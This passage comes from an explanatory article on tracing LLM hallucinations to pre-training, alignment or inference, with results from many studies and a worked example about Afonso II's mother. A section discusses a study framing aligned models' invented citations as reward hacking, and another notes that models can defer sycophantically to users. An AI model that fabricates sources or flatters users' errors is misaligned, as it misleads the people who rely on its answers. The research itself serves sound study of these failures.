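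Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to correct this. It computes the probabilities for each token $y$ twice, once with the document and once without, and favours the tokens that the document made more likely:

$$p(y)\ \propto\ \frac{p(y\mid\text{document, question})^{1+\alpha}}{p(y\mid\text{question})^{\alpha}}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Mars 40% with the document, and 95% and 1% without it. At $\alpha=0.5$, Mars rises from 40% to about 84%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly doubles the computation. It also strengthens the influence of whatever the prompt contains, including a false document or a user's mistake, so it could make sycophancy worse.

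Models may also use memory to fill gaps in what they see. In *TuringSpace*, the models seemed to use general knowledge to guess a plausible path through a puzzle instead of examining the screenshot closely. *HalluWorld* (2026) avoids most conflicts with memory by asking about small artificial worlds described in the prompt, but models still make mistakes. The lowest hallucination rate on its hardest grid worlds was 15.5%, for OpenAI's o3. Reasoning lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 only from 19.5% to 17.8%. So an answer that contradicts the prompt doesn't by itself show that the model relied on memory over the prompt, because the model may have misread the text.

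### Long prompts

Models use supplied text less reliably as it gets longer. Roig measured this by generating documents from a database of invented facts, so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were about people or things not mentioned in the documents, or about details that a document left out, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
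|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.2% | 7 |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.2% | 5 |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.3% | 0 |

The table shows results at each model's best temperature. Fewer models were tested on longer prompts, and GLM 4.5, the best model at the first two lengths, was not in the last test, so it is safer to compare each model with itself across lengths. GLM 4.6 fabricated 7% of answers at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, while Qwen3 Next rose only from 7% to 10%. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current frontier models.

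A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still invent facts that aren't there. With 32,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. A developer who tests only whether a model can find information in a long document will miss this problem.

Huang and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted as the text grows, since it is spread over more tokens. Long prompts may also make models check their work less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models continued the same reasoning with and without a long passage of extra text in the prompt. With the extra text, they checked their work less often and less effectively. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" narrowed the gap in accuracy but did not close it.

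*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found that inserting blocks of text into a long task disrupted a running count far more than it disrupted the simple operation at each step.

### False citations and web search

Web search supplies facts that a model's weights may lack, but the model still has to read the pages and report them correctly. *HalluHard* tests both. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Models rarely cite sources in programming answers. In the other three subjects, an automatic judge checks whether each cited source exists and whether its text supports the claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three subjects and sampled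 up to five claims per response.

Search reduced the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. However, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search on programming questions, as did GPT-5.2 on legal ones.

The next table separates the two kinds of failure on the research questions. A claim with a false reference normally fails the content check too, so the last column subtracts these claims to estimate how often a model cited a real source that did not support the claim.

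| Model | False reference | Unsupported content | Real source, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the false references for both models. Unsupported content fell by less, 30% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 improved almost entirely by citing sources that exist, and it misreported real sources about as often as before. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may therefore find the right paper, see only a summary and invent the details. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content decisions, so the content figures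 are less certain.

Hallucination also became more common in later turns, except in programming, where the questions tended to narrow. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of false references from the first turn reappeared later, which supports this explanation, although most were not repeated. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

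### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax bottleneck comes from the way the last layer computes probabilities. The layer gives each token $i$ a score, $z_i=h\cdot w_i$, by multiplying an internal vector $h$ by that token's vector $w_i$. A model has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Suppose the vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man". If the model scores "king" and "woman" equally because either would fit the sentence, at least one of "queen" and "man" must score at least as high.

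The softmax bottleneck limits which word probabilities a model can express, but the evidence that it causes hallucinations is weak. Huang and colleagues cite Chang and McCallum, who found that models struggle to rank the right next words highest when those words fall into several separate groups. This finding concerns word probabilities, and Huang and colleagues don't say how many false statements result from it. Most factual questions also have a single right answer, which a softmax output layer can usually express.

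### Errors that inference creates or reveals

The counterfactual test of origin gives clear results in several of these cases. If a model gives the right date a probability of 95% and random sampling picks another one, greedy decoding would have prevented the error. If a false "no" leads the model to give a false factorisation, removing the "no" would have prevented the second error. If a model answers incorrectly when given a very long prompt but correctly when given only the relevant pages, the error originates in the prompt's length.

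Web search and context-aware decoding are safeguards, so an error that either would have prevented did not necessarily originate in inference. The same is true of an error that a different random sample would have avoided. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a wrong date and 30% to the right one, sampling will sometimes produce the right date. But training made the wrong date the most likely answer, so when sampling produces it, the error comes from training.

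Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tried to measure how often the surrounding text creates an error. They gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a larger model found the step where the hallucination occurred. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question for the small model. Nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the small model got right when asked separately.

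This suggests that inference created most of the errors, but asking the question separately also gave the model a second chance. Suppose a model correctly answers a certain kind of question 60% of the time, whatever text comes before it. It would correct 60% of its errors on a second attempt, even though the earlier reasoning had no effect. Sampling both the original step and the separate question many times would show whether the reasoning made the error more likely. Without that comparison, 70% is probably an overestimate of the share of errors that the preceding text caused.

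## Tracing a single wrong answer to its source

The text of a wrong answer doesn't show which stage produced it, so an investigator has to run further tests. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Confirm that the answer is false and that the model stated it with confidence.
2. Check whether the prompt contained the right answer or suggested the wrong one.
3. Rephrase the question and sample more answers.
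4. Compare the base and aligned models, if their weights are open.
5. Search the training corpus, if it is open.
6. Record every stage that contributed.

Anyone who can query the model can carry out the first three steps. These steps can save a lot of work, since there is no point in searching trillions of training tokens for a falsehood that the user typed into the prompt.

In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a user asks who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and the model names Queen Urraca of Castile. Afonso married Urraca in 1206. His mother was Dulce of Aragon, the wife of Sancho I. The survey gives only the question and the answer, so all the test results for this example are invented for illustration.

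### Confirming the error

Historians call Afonso's mother Dulce of Aragon or Dulce of Barcelona, and the survey calls her Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. A person should therefore check the answer instead of relying on an automatic match. Urraca is a different woman, so the answer is wrong.

It also helps to check whether the wrong answer is the right answer to a different question. Urraca of Castile was Afonso's wife, which suggests that the model confused two of his relatives. If it had answered "Petronilla", it might instead have confused Afonso with Alfonso II of Aragon, who was Dulce's brother and Petronilla's son.

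An answer that expresses no doubt counts as confident. Also asking the model for a confidence score adds little. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models often gave high scores to wrong answers, and scores near zero mostly accompanied refusals or statements that the model didn't know.

The investigator should also save the full prompt, the model version and the decoding settings before going further. Without them, a later test may fail to reproduce the error for reasons unrelated to its origin.

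### Checking the prompt

The prompt includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents a search tool fetched. If the prompt contained the right answer, the model failed to use it. If it contained the wrong answer, the model may have copied it or deferred to the user. Removing or correcting the relevant passage and asking again several times will show whether the passage affected the answer.

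With open weights, an investigator can also measure how much the model attended to the earlier text. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models attended less to earlier text when writing unfaithful summaries than when writing faithful ones. The same measure didn't separate true from false answers in a test of factual errors, so it may help explain why a model misread a document, but probably not why it gave a wrong answer from memory.

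The question about Afonso contains one true claim, that he was the third king of Portugal. If there were no earlier turns or documents, the prompt neither supplied the right answer nor suggested the wrong one, so the model had to answer from memory.

### The re-elicitation test

The next step is to find out whether the model can give the right answer at all. Kim and colleagues propose a formal version of this, which they call a re-elicitation test. The tester puts the question in other ways that mean the same thing and add no hints, varies the instructions and the decoding settings, and checks every response. The result puts the original error into one of three classes:

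- It is a **semantic illusion** if the model gives the right answer under at least one condition.
- It is a **confabulation** if the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty.
- It is **expressed uncertainty** if the model never gives the right answer but expresses uncertainty at least once.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in a patient's memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that a semantic illusion concerns a fact the model can access but uses inconsistently, while a confabulation concerns a fact that is missing or inaccessible.

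They tested the scheme on trivia and other short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases. Three instructions asked only for a short answer, and a fourth, used in a separate version of the test, told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The five decoding settings were greedy decoding, plus temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 with each of two forms of nucleus sampling. Without the fourth instruction, this makes 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 conditions per question.

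Most of the benefit came from the first ten paraphrases. Labels based on about ten agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Changing the decoding settings mattered less. Llama's responses had identical wording across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

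Ten paraphrases is a sensible number for labelling thousands of questions, but it may be too few for one important error. In a typical semantic illusion, Llama answered 13% of the paraphrases correctly. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of success, all ten would fail about a quarter of the time, and the tester would wrongly label the error a confabulation. With 30 paraphrases, all would fail less than 2% of the time.

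Extra prompts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to show that the model can produce it. An error counts as a confabulation only if the model fails under every condition tested, so another paraphrase can always overturn that label. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper bound on the share of errors where the model cannot produce the right answer. Extra prompts can also reveal uncertainty, as when the instruction that invited "I don't know" moved most confabulations into the class of expressed uncertainty.

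The test's weakness is that it counts a single lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picked birthdays at random would hit the right date at least once in 450 independent tries about 71% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely on average, which rules out hints in the wording but not lucky guesses. Reporting how often the right answer appears is therefore more informative than the label alone. Asking a control question of the same type also helps, because it shows how often the model gives that same answer where it would be wrong.

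Suppose greedy decoding gives "Urraca" for eight of ten paraphrases of the question about Afonso and "Dulce" for two. In 20 samples of the original question at temperature 1, the model answers "Urraca" 17 times, "Dulce" twice and "Petronilla" once. The error is a semantic illusion. The model never names Dulce when asked about ten other medieval kings who were not her sons, so its correct answers of "Dulce" are probably not guesses. Bad luck in decoding is also an unlikely explanation, because "Urraca" is the model's usual answer across the samples.

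### Why the labels don't name a stage

The test changes only how the model runs, so it can't show how training produced the error. The corpus may have lacked the right answer, pre-training may have failed to store it, or fine-tuning may have made the model forget it. The error would be a confabulation in all three cases.

A semantic illusion originates in inference only if something in the original prompt or settings turned a usually right answer into a wrong one. Correcting the error with a different prompt is not enough to show this. If pre-training left the right answer weakly stored, a new wording can happen to recover it even though the original question was perfectly clear. In the Afonso example, most wordings fail, so the original wording's failure was typical.

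Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Asked for the most important ways to classify hallucinations, 19 included the availability of knowledge and 18 included causal origin (whether the error comes from training data or from inference). Kim and colleagues suggest that their classes reflect both, but the test measures only whether knowledge is accessible.

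### Whether the label predicts a remedy

The labels are more useful for choosing a remedy. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question, without the paraphrases or the label. The table shows how common each class was and how well the uncertainty-based methods handled it. Each correction rate is the share of detected errors that the method corrected.

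| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **With "I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction rates is large and appears in both versions. Part of it follows from how the labels are defined. A confabulation has already persisted through hundreds of changes in wording and decoding, so another change at inference is unlikely to correct it. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better, but corrected only about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added text often didn't contain the missing fact.

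The detection results are less certain. On average, the methods missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation to say "I don't know", with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points between methods. Among the methods based on uncertainty, those that read a model's internal states detected confabulations best. Those that relied on doubt in the written answer did worst, as expected, since a confabulation contains no written doubt.

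Researchers often don't check whether an error survives a change of prompt. In an audit of 91 papers, Kim and colleagues found that 15% concluded that a model needed new knowledge, and 11% did so without this check. Those figures cover only the 31 papers that had passed two earlier filters, on how they defined hallucination and treated uncertainty. In the full list, 48 papers fall under "needs knowledge", and 41 of them didn't test other prompts. The list includes benchmarks such as HALOGEN and HalluLens, which were designed to measure errors rather than repair them, so counting them is somewhat unfair.

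For someone investigating a single error, the lesson is to try ten paraphrases before buying a search tool or retraining the model.

### Ignorance or error despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) set a much higher standard for knowledge. They showed each model three solved examples before each question, then took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. If all six were right, they counted the model as knowing the fact. If none was right, they attributed any wrong answer to ignorance. They left out questions with one to five right answers, because the cause of errors on those questions is harder to identify.

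They then asked the known questions again in four other settings. The mildest added an instruction to be factual and precise. Another phrased the request in the voice of an invented persona, a third described a weak student guessing in a test, and the last put three wrong answers to other questions in the prompt. Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights now got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. Wrong answers in the prompt caused the most errors, at 11–24%, but the instruction to be factual also produced errors on 4–12% of known questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox.

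These results show that a model can answer wrongly despite knowing the right answer, even when nothing in the prompt is false. They don't show that the instruction itself was harmful, because that setting also used one solved example instead of three. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can even be certain of such wrong answers, so a high probability doesn't rule out this kind of error.

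The distinction also affects which remedies work. When Simhi and colleagues told the models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the instruction corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but at most about 3% of the errors made from ignorance. The models also differed in which known questions they got wrong, so an investigator should test the exact model that made the error rather than a similar one.

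The tests that Calderon and colleagues used to separate storage from recall suggest three more checks: letting the model continue a document that was probably in its training data, reversing the question, and letting the model reason before it answers. The researchers sampled eight responses each time and counted a question as answered if most gradable responses were right.

Allowing a model to reason is especially informative because, in models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they apparently hadn't stored. Changing a question from near-verbatim to more natural wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Semantic illusions could still exist, since a new wording can correct some answers and spoil others without changing the average. But the result suggests that after ten paraphrases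 have failed, reversing the question or allowing reasoning may reveal more than another paraphrase.

Suppose the model reads a passage about Afonso that breaks off just before his mother's name, and completes it with "Dulce" in seven of eight attempts. With reasoning switched on, it answers the original question correctly in eight of ten. These results are good evidence that the model has stored the right answer. The completion is slightly weaker evidence if the passage names Afonso's father, because the model might know only that Dulce was Sancho I's wife.

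The three studies would classify this error differently. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because "Dulce" appeared at least once. Simhi and colleagues would probably leave it out, because a model that occasionally gives the right answer falls between their two groups. Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as stored but not directly known. An investigator who writes "the model knew the answer" should therefore say which test the model passed.

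### Errors that repeat

How often a model gives the right answer and whether it keeps giving the same wrong answer are separate measurements, but papers often call both "consistency". Papers also use "confabulation" in opposite ways. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates persistent falsehoods, which it links to outdated or flawed training data, from random but plausible ones, and notes that researchers sometimes call the random errors confabulations. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist under every prompt.

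Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) make a similar division in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. They attribute transient hallucinations, which vary from sample to sample, to missing knowledge. They attribute stubborn hallucinations, where the model repeats the same wrong answer with high confidence, to memorised errors or shortcuts. Kim and colleagues instead link persistent errors to knowledge that is missing or out of reach. The two accounts may still be compatible, because a model can be wrong every time while giving a different wrong answer each time. Kim and colleagues would call that a confabulation, and Liew and colleagues would call it transient.

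Recording both measurements avoids the problem. The table gives likely explanations, which further tests can check.

| | The same wrong answer repeats | The wrong answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| **The right answer sometimes appears** | A stronger association may be overriding a stored fact | The fact may be weakly stored, or the right answers may be guesses |
| **The right answer never appears** | The model may have copied a falsehood, or may be overconfident | The fact may be missing, or stored but out of reach |

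Stubborn errors are hard to detect by resampling because the model keeps giving the same answer, as it would for a true fact. Liew and colleagues try to distinguish these errors from true facts by how sensitive the model is to small disturbances. They reason that a true fact usually has support from many contexts in training, so a small change to the weights hardly affects the answer, while a stubborn error may depend on a few unusual patterns and so be more fragile.

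Measuring this directly is expensive in a large model, so they disturb the question instead. The method first treats the model's own answer as if it were correct and picks out the name in it. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights in the network's last block would affect the probability of that name. Finally, it adds random noise to the internal representation of the question and calculates the gradient again. The score is

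$$S=\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{noisy}})\bigr),$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{noisy}}$ are the gradients without and with noise. The first factor is the size of the original gradient, and the second is zero if the noise leaves its direction unchanged. A high score suggests a hallucination.

The score detected errors better than comparison methods based on variation between samples or on internal representations. It also correlated strongly (0.855) with a direct measure of fragility, which was on average 2.5 times as high for stubborn errors as for facts. This supports the claim that stubborn errors and facts differ inside the model. The score can't confirm the hypothesis that stubborn errors come from memorising sparse or noisy patterns during training. Zucchet and colleagues found that small models can also be overconfident about people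 who never appeared in their training data.

When asked about Afonso's mother, the model answered "Urraca" in 17 of 20 samples. The right answer appeared occasionally, which suggests that the link between Afonso and his wife is overriding a weaker link to his mother. Until someone checks the training corpus, it is still possible that the model copied a false statement from it.

### Signals inside the model

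With open weights, an investigator can look for signs of knowledge that doesn't reach the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is among the papers that argue from internal representations that models store facts they fail to express. Calderon and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of these results, which is that the model may be able to express the fact, but only in a context that resembles its training text. If they are right, giving the model such a context may reveal the same knowledge without access to the weights.

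Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to separate right answers, errors made from ignorance and errors made despite knowing the answer. The classifiers were 60–70% accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers and around 50% accurate in the other settings, compared with 33% by chance. The internal states therefore contain some information about the type of error, but not enough to classify a single answer with confidence.

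Other researchers have changed the internal signals, which gives better evidence of a cause. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Some patterns were active for people or films the model could recall facts about, and others for those it couldn't. By artificially strengthening these patterns, they made a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

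Anthropic found a similar mechanism in its Claude models and introduced the research in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to known names can override this. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made things up when the researchers added a signal of familiarity.

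This can go wrong without any interference when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer.

An error of this kind may involve two stages. A model can learn to recognise names in pre-training and to decline questions in alignment, and the error occurs when recognising a name stops it from declining. "Afonso II" is probably familiar to most large models, which could explain why the model answered rather than declined, but not why it gave the wrong answer "Urraca".

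### Comparing checkpoints and searching the corpus

If the developer has released the base model, the investigator can give it and the aligned model the same solved examples, including some that end in "I don't know", and compare their answers.

Suppose the investigator tries ten sets of examples. The base model answers "Urraca" with seven of them and "Dulce" with three, while the aligned model's split is eight to two. That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that alignment created the error. But the average probability of "Urraca" is 55% in the base model and 85% in the aligned one. Alignment has made the model more confident in an existing error, which makes the error harder to notice by resampling.

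If the base model had instead answered "Dulce" with nine of the ten sets, alignment would be the most likely source of the error, and the next step would be to test the checkpoints after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. If the base model had usually said "I don't know", alignment might have trained it to guess.

If the corpus is open, a search can show whether the model could have copied the false answer from it. Searching for documents that name both Afonso and Urraca is not enough, because accurate biographies of Afonso mention his wife as well as his mother. Someone has to read what the documents say about the relationship. Suppose 900 documents mention Afonso with Urraca and 120 mention him with Dulce. In a sample of 50 from the larger group, every document that states the relationship calls Urraca his wife, and a search for phrases calling her his mother finds nothing.

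The corpus then contains the right answer and apparently no false one, so Ravichander and colleagues would class the error as Type A. Most likely, the more frequent association with Urraca overrides the rarer fact about Dulce. The counts alone don't prove this, but retraining the model without some of the Urraca documents would test it directly.

An easier check is to ask the same question about 30 other kings. If the model tends to name the wife instead of the mother when the corpus mentions the wife more often, the explanation becomes more convincing. Training the finished model on extra documents about Dulce is a poor test because it could correct the answer whatever caused the error.

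### Recording every stage that contributed

The record should separate what produced the wrong answer from what made it more confident or failed to stop it. It should also keep the evidence for each entry, so that someone else can disagree with one conclusion without repeating the whole investigation. For the illustrative results, it might look like this:

| Stage | Contribution | Evidence | Confidence |
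|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A frequent association with Afonso's wife overrides the stored fact about his mother | The base model makes the same error; the corpus links him with Urraca more often and contains no known falsehood | Moderate, until the check on other kings |
| Alignment | Makes the wrong answer more probable, but probably didn't create it | The probability of "Urraca" rises from 55% to 85% | High for the rise, moderate for the rest |
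| Inference | None found | The prompt contains nothing false; most wordings and samples give the same error | High |

Reasoning before answering corrected the error in eight of ten attempts, but it isn't listed under inference because it is a safeguard, and its absence didn't cause the error. A developer should still record it separately, because adding it takes much less work than changing the pre-training data.

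With a closed model, the investigation would have ended after the third step. By then, an investigator would know that the prompt didn't cause the error, that the model usually gives the same wrong answer, and that it can produce the right one. They wouldn't know whether pre-training or alignment made "Urraca" the usual answer, so they should record the origin as "training, stage unknown".

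## Where classification by stage breaks down

Many wrong answers depend on more than one stage, and these may have no single origin. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, conclude from earlier research that hallucinations arise from interactions among data, architecture and inference. They support this by listing causes in each area, which shows that there are several causes but not that they interact. When causes do interact, it is hard even to count the errors each stage produced.

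### Counting the same error twice

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions. The model lacks the facts for 40 of them and has not learned to say "I don't know", so it gives 40 wrong answers. The developer could add the missing facts to the pre-training corpus, or could use alignment to teach the model to abstain when it lacks a fact. If both changes work perfectly, these are the wrong answers that remain:

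| | Model always answers | Model abstains when it lacks a fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts missing** | 40 | 0 |
| **Facts supplied** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model makes 40 errors, and either supplying the missing facts in pre-training or teaching the model to abstain during alignment would prevent all of them. If we credit each stage with the errors its change would prevent, we count 80 errors instead of 40, because each error required both a missing fact and a failure to abstain. Any claim that a certain percentage of hallucinations comes from pre-training has to account for this double counting.

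One fix is a rule that adding a safeguard doesn't count as undoing a cause. All 40 errors then belong to pre-training, because alignment only failed to stop them. But treating a missing fact as a fault and missing abstention as the lack of a safeguard is a judgment about what each stage should do. Nobody expects a corpus to contain everyone's birthday, so we could equally say the fault is answering anyway. The rule also fails if the model used to abstain on these questions and reinforcement learning removed that behavior, as it removed some refusals in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Undoing that change would prevent all 40 errors, so they would count under both stages and the total would again be 80.

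The count can also be too low. Suppose a corpus repeats the myth that Edison invented the telephone, and a user's question asserts it too. If the developer corrects only the corpus, the model may still repeat the user's claim, and if the user corrects only the question, the model may still repeat the myth from the corpus. When neither correction alone prevents the error, this way of counting gives it no origin.

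The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up. It takes every order in which the developer could make the changes and averages how many further errors each change prevents. Whichever change comes first prevents 40 errors and leaves none for the other. Writing $v$ for the number of errors that a set of changes prevents, the share for supplying the facts ($F$) alongside abstention ($A$) is

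$$\phi_F=\tfrac12\,v(F)+\tfrac12\,\bigl[v(F,A)-v(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12(40)+\tfrac12(40-40)=20.$$

Abstention gets the other 20.

This equal split is a convention. The table already contains the result of every combination of the two changes, and it fits a split of 40 and 0 equally well, which someone might prefer because pre-training happens first. The Shapley value also depends on how finely we divide the stages. If supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could each have taught abstention, there are three changes that would each prevent all 40 errors, and each gets a third of the total. Pre-training's share then falls from 20 to 13.3, although the model and its answers are the same.

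Some methods of measurement obscure the problem, and better measurement would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of skipping a training stage with an approximation that adds up the effects of separate training steps, so it can't represent two changes that prevent the same errors. They acknowledge that the approximation may be insufficient when higher-order effects, such as this overlap, are large.

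### When a prompt's effect depends on training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found a strong interaction between alignment and the prompt. The experiment put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to 12 checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two citations. The table shows the estimated probability that a response contained an invented citation or one that did not support the claim.

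| | Question only | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| **Aligned models** | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Dropping the request would lower the 73.7% rate by 39.5 points, and returning to the base models would lower it by 72.9. These reductions add up to 112 points, more than the whole rate. The Shapley value would attribute 49 points of the 65-point rise from 9.0% to 73.7% to alignment, and 16 to the request. But the request lowered the rate by 8 points in base models and raised it by about 40 in aligned ones, so the 16-point average doesn't describe its effect on either.

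The low figures for base models may reflect how rarely they cite anything rather than greater care. The OLMo 2 base model cited something in only 5.3% of its responses across all the prompts, compared with 76.3% for the final version, so it had few chances to invent a citation. Another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations. The rise in aligned models is better established, since it appeared in all three subjects and a request for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than a request for a similarly long answer.

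Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result, since alignment teaches a model to supply what the user requests, even when it knows no suitable source. Labelling such an error "alignment" or "inference" alone leaves out half of the explanation. "An aligned model that was asked for citations" is a longer label, but a developer can see from it which combination to test.

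### A successful remedy doesn't reveal the origin

Some methods reduce errors learned in pre-training without changing the model's weights. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI). They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to find directions that separated true answers from false ones, then shifted the activity in the "true" direction as the model generated text. This roughly doubled the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an early assistant. Around the same time, Chuang and colleagues proposed DoLa, which favours possible next tokens whose scores rise from an earlier layer to the final one. It also improved results on TruthfulQA.

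If hallucinations always originated at the stage where a fix worked, these results would move the myths in TruthfulQA from pre-training to inference, even though neither method changed the pre-training in which the model learned them.

If a change in decoding reliably makes the model give the right date, the model must have stored something about it, so the date probably wasn't missing from the corpus. But the error could still have originated at any of several stages. The date may have appeared too rarely during pre-training, or fine-tuning may have made it harder to recall.

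A later test shows that we can infer little from partial success. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Huang group that wrote the survey, tried five methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it. They focused on confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. DoLa removed 27 of 324 confident errors (8.3%) and preserved 97.1% of correct answers. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 18 and preserved only 65.2% of correct answers.

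The same weights and decoding rule produced all 324 errors, so it makes no sense to say that the 27 began at inference and the other 297 in training. DoLa may fail because the right answer ranks too low among the model's candidate tokens for DoLa to bring it to the top. In more than a third of the confident errors that Huang, Li and colleagues examined in Mistral 7B, the right answer's token ranked below 50th.

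Changing the training gives better evidence of an error's origin, provided the change prevents some of the errors. In the same study, one Mistral 7B model underwent preference tuning for up to ten passes through the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Preference tuning is the origin of that increase, because stopping after one pass would have avoided it.

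Limiting how far training could push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes, to 1,559. After a single pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The experiment therefore shows the damage that prolonged preference tuning can do, but provides much less evidence about the effects of a normal amount.

### Measurements after each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions after every stage. The last column is calculated from the other two.

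| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference tuning | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every stage, and confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was right. Alignment may not have created all the additional errors, because some may be wrong answers that the base model already gave, now stated with more confidence.

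Comparing the total number of wrong answers would help, but the paper gives conflicting figures. Its main comparison shows instruction tuning lowering Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, while its breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set of questions and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. The results are good evidence that alignment made errors harder to catch, but these conflicting figures leave it unclear whether alignment also made errors more common.

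Naboulsi tested the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoints along with those of two other models, and found a different pattern. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated rate of fabrication across the three models rose from 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, after which the rate flattened. By contrast, the number of confident errors in the table grew most during preference tuning and kept growing during reinforcement learning. So even for one model, the stage that appears to add the most errors depends on which kind of error a researcher counts.

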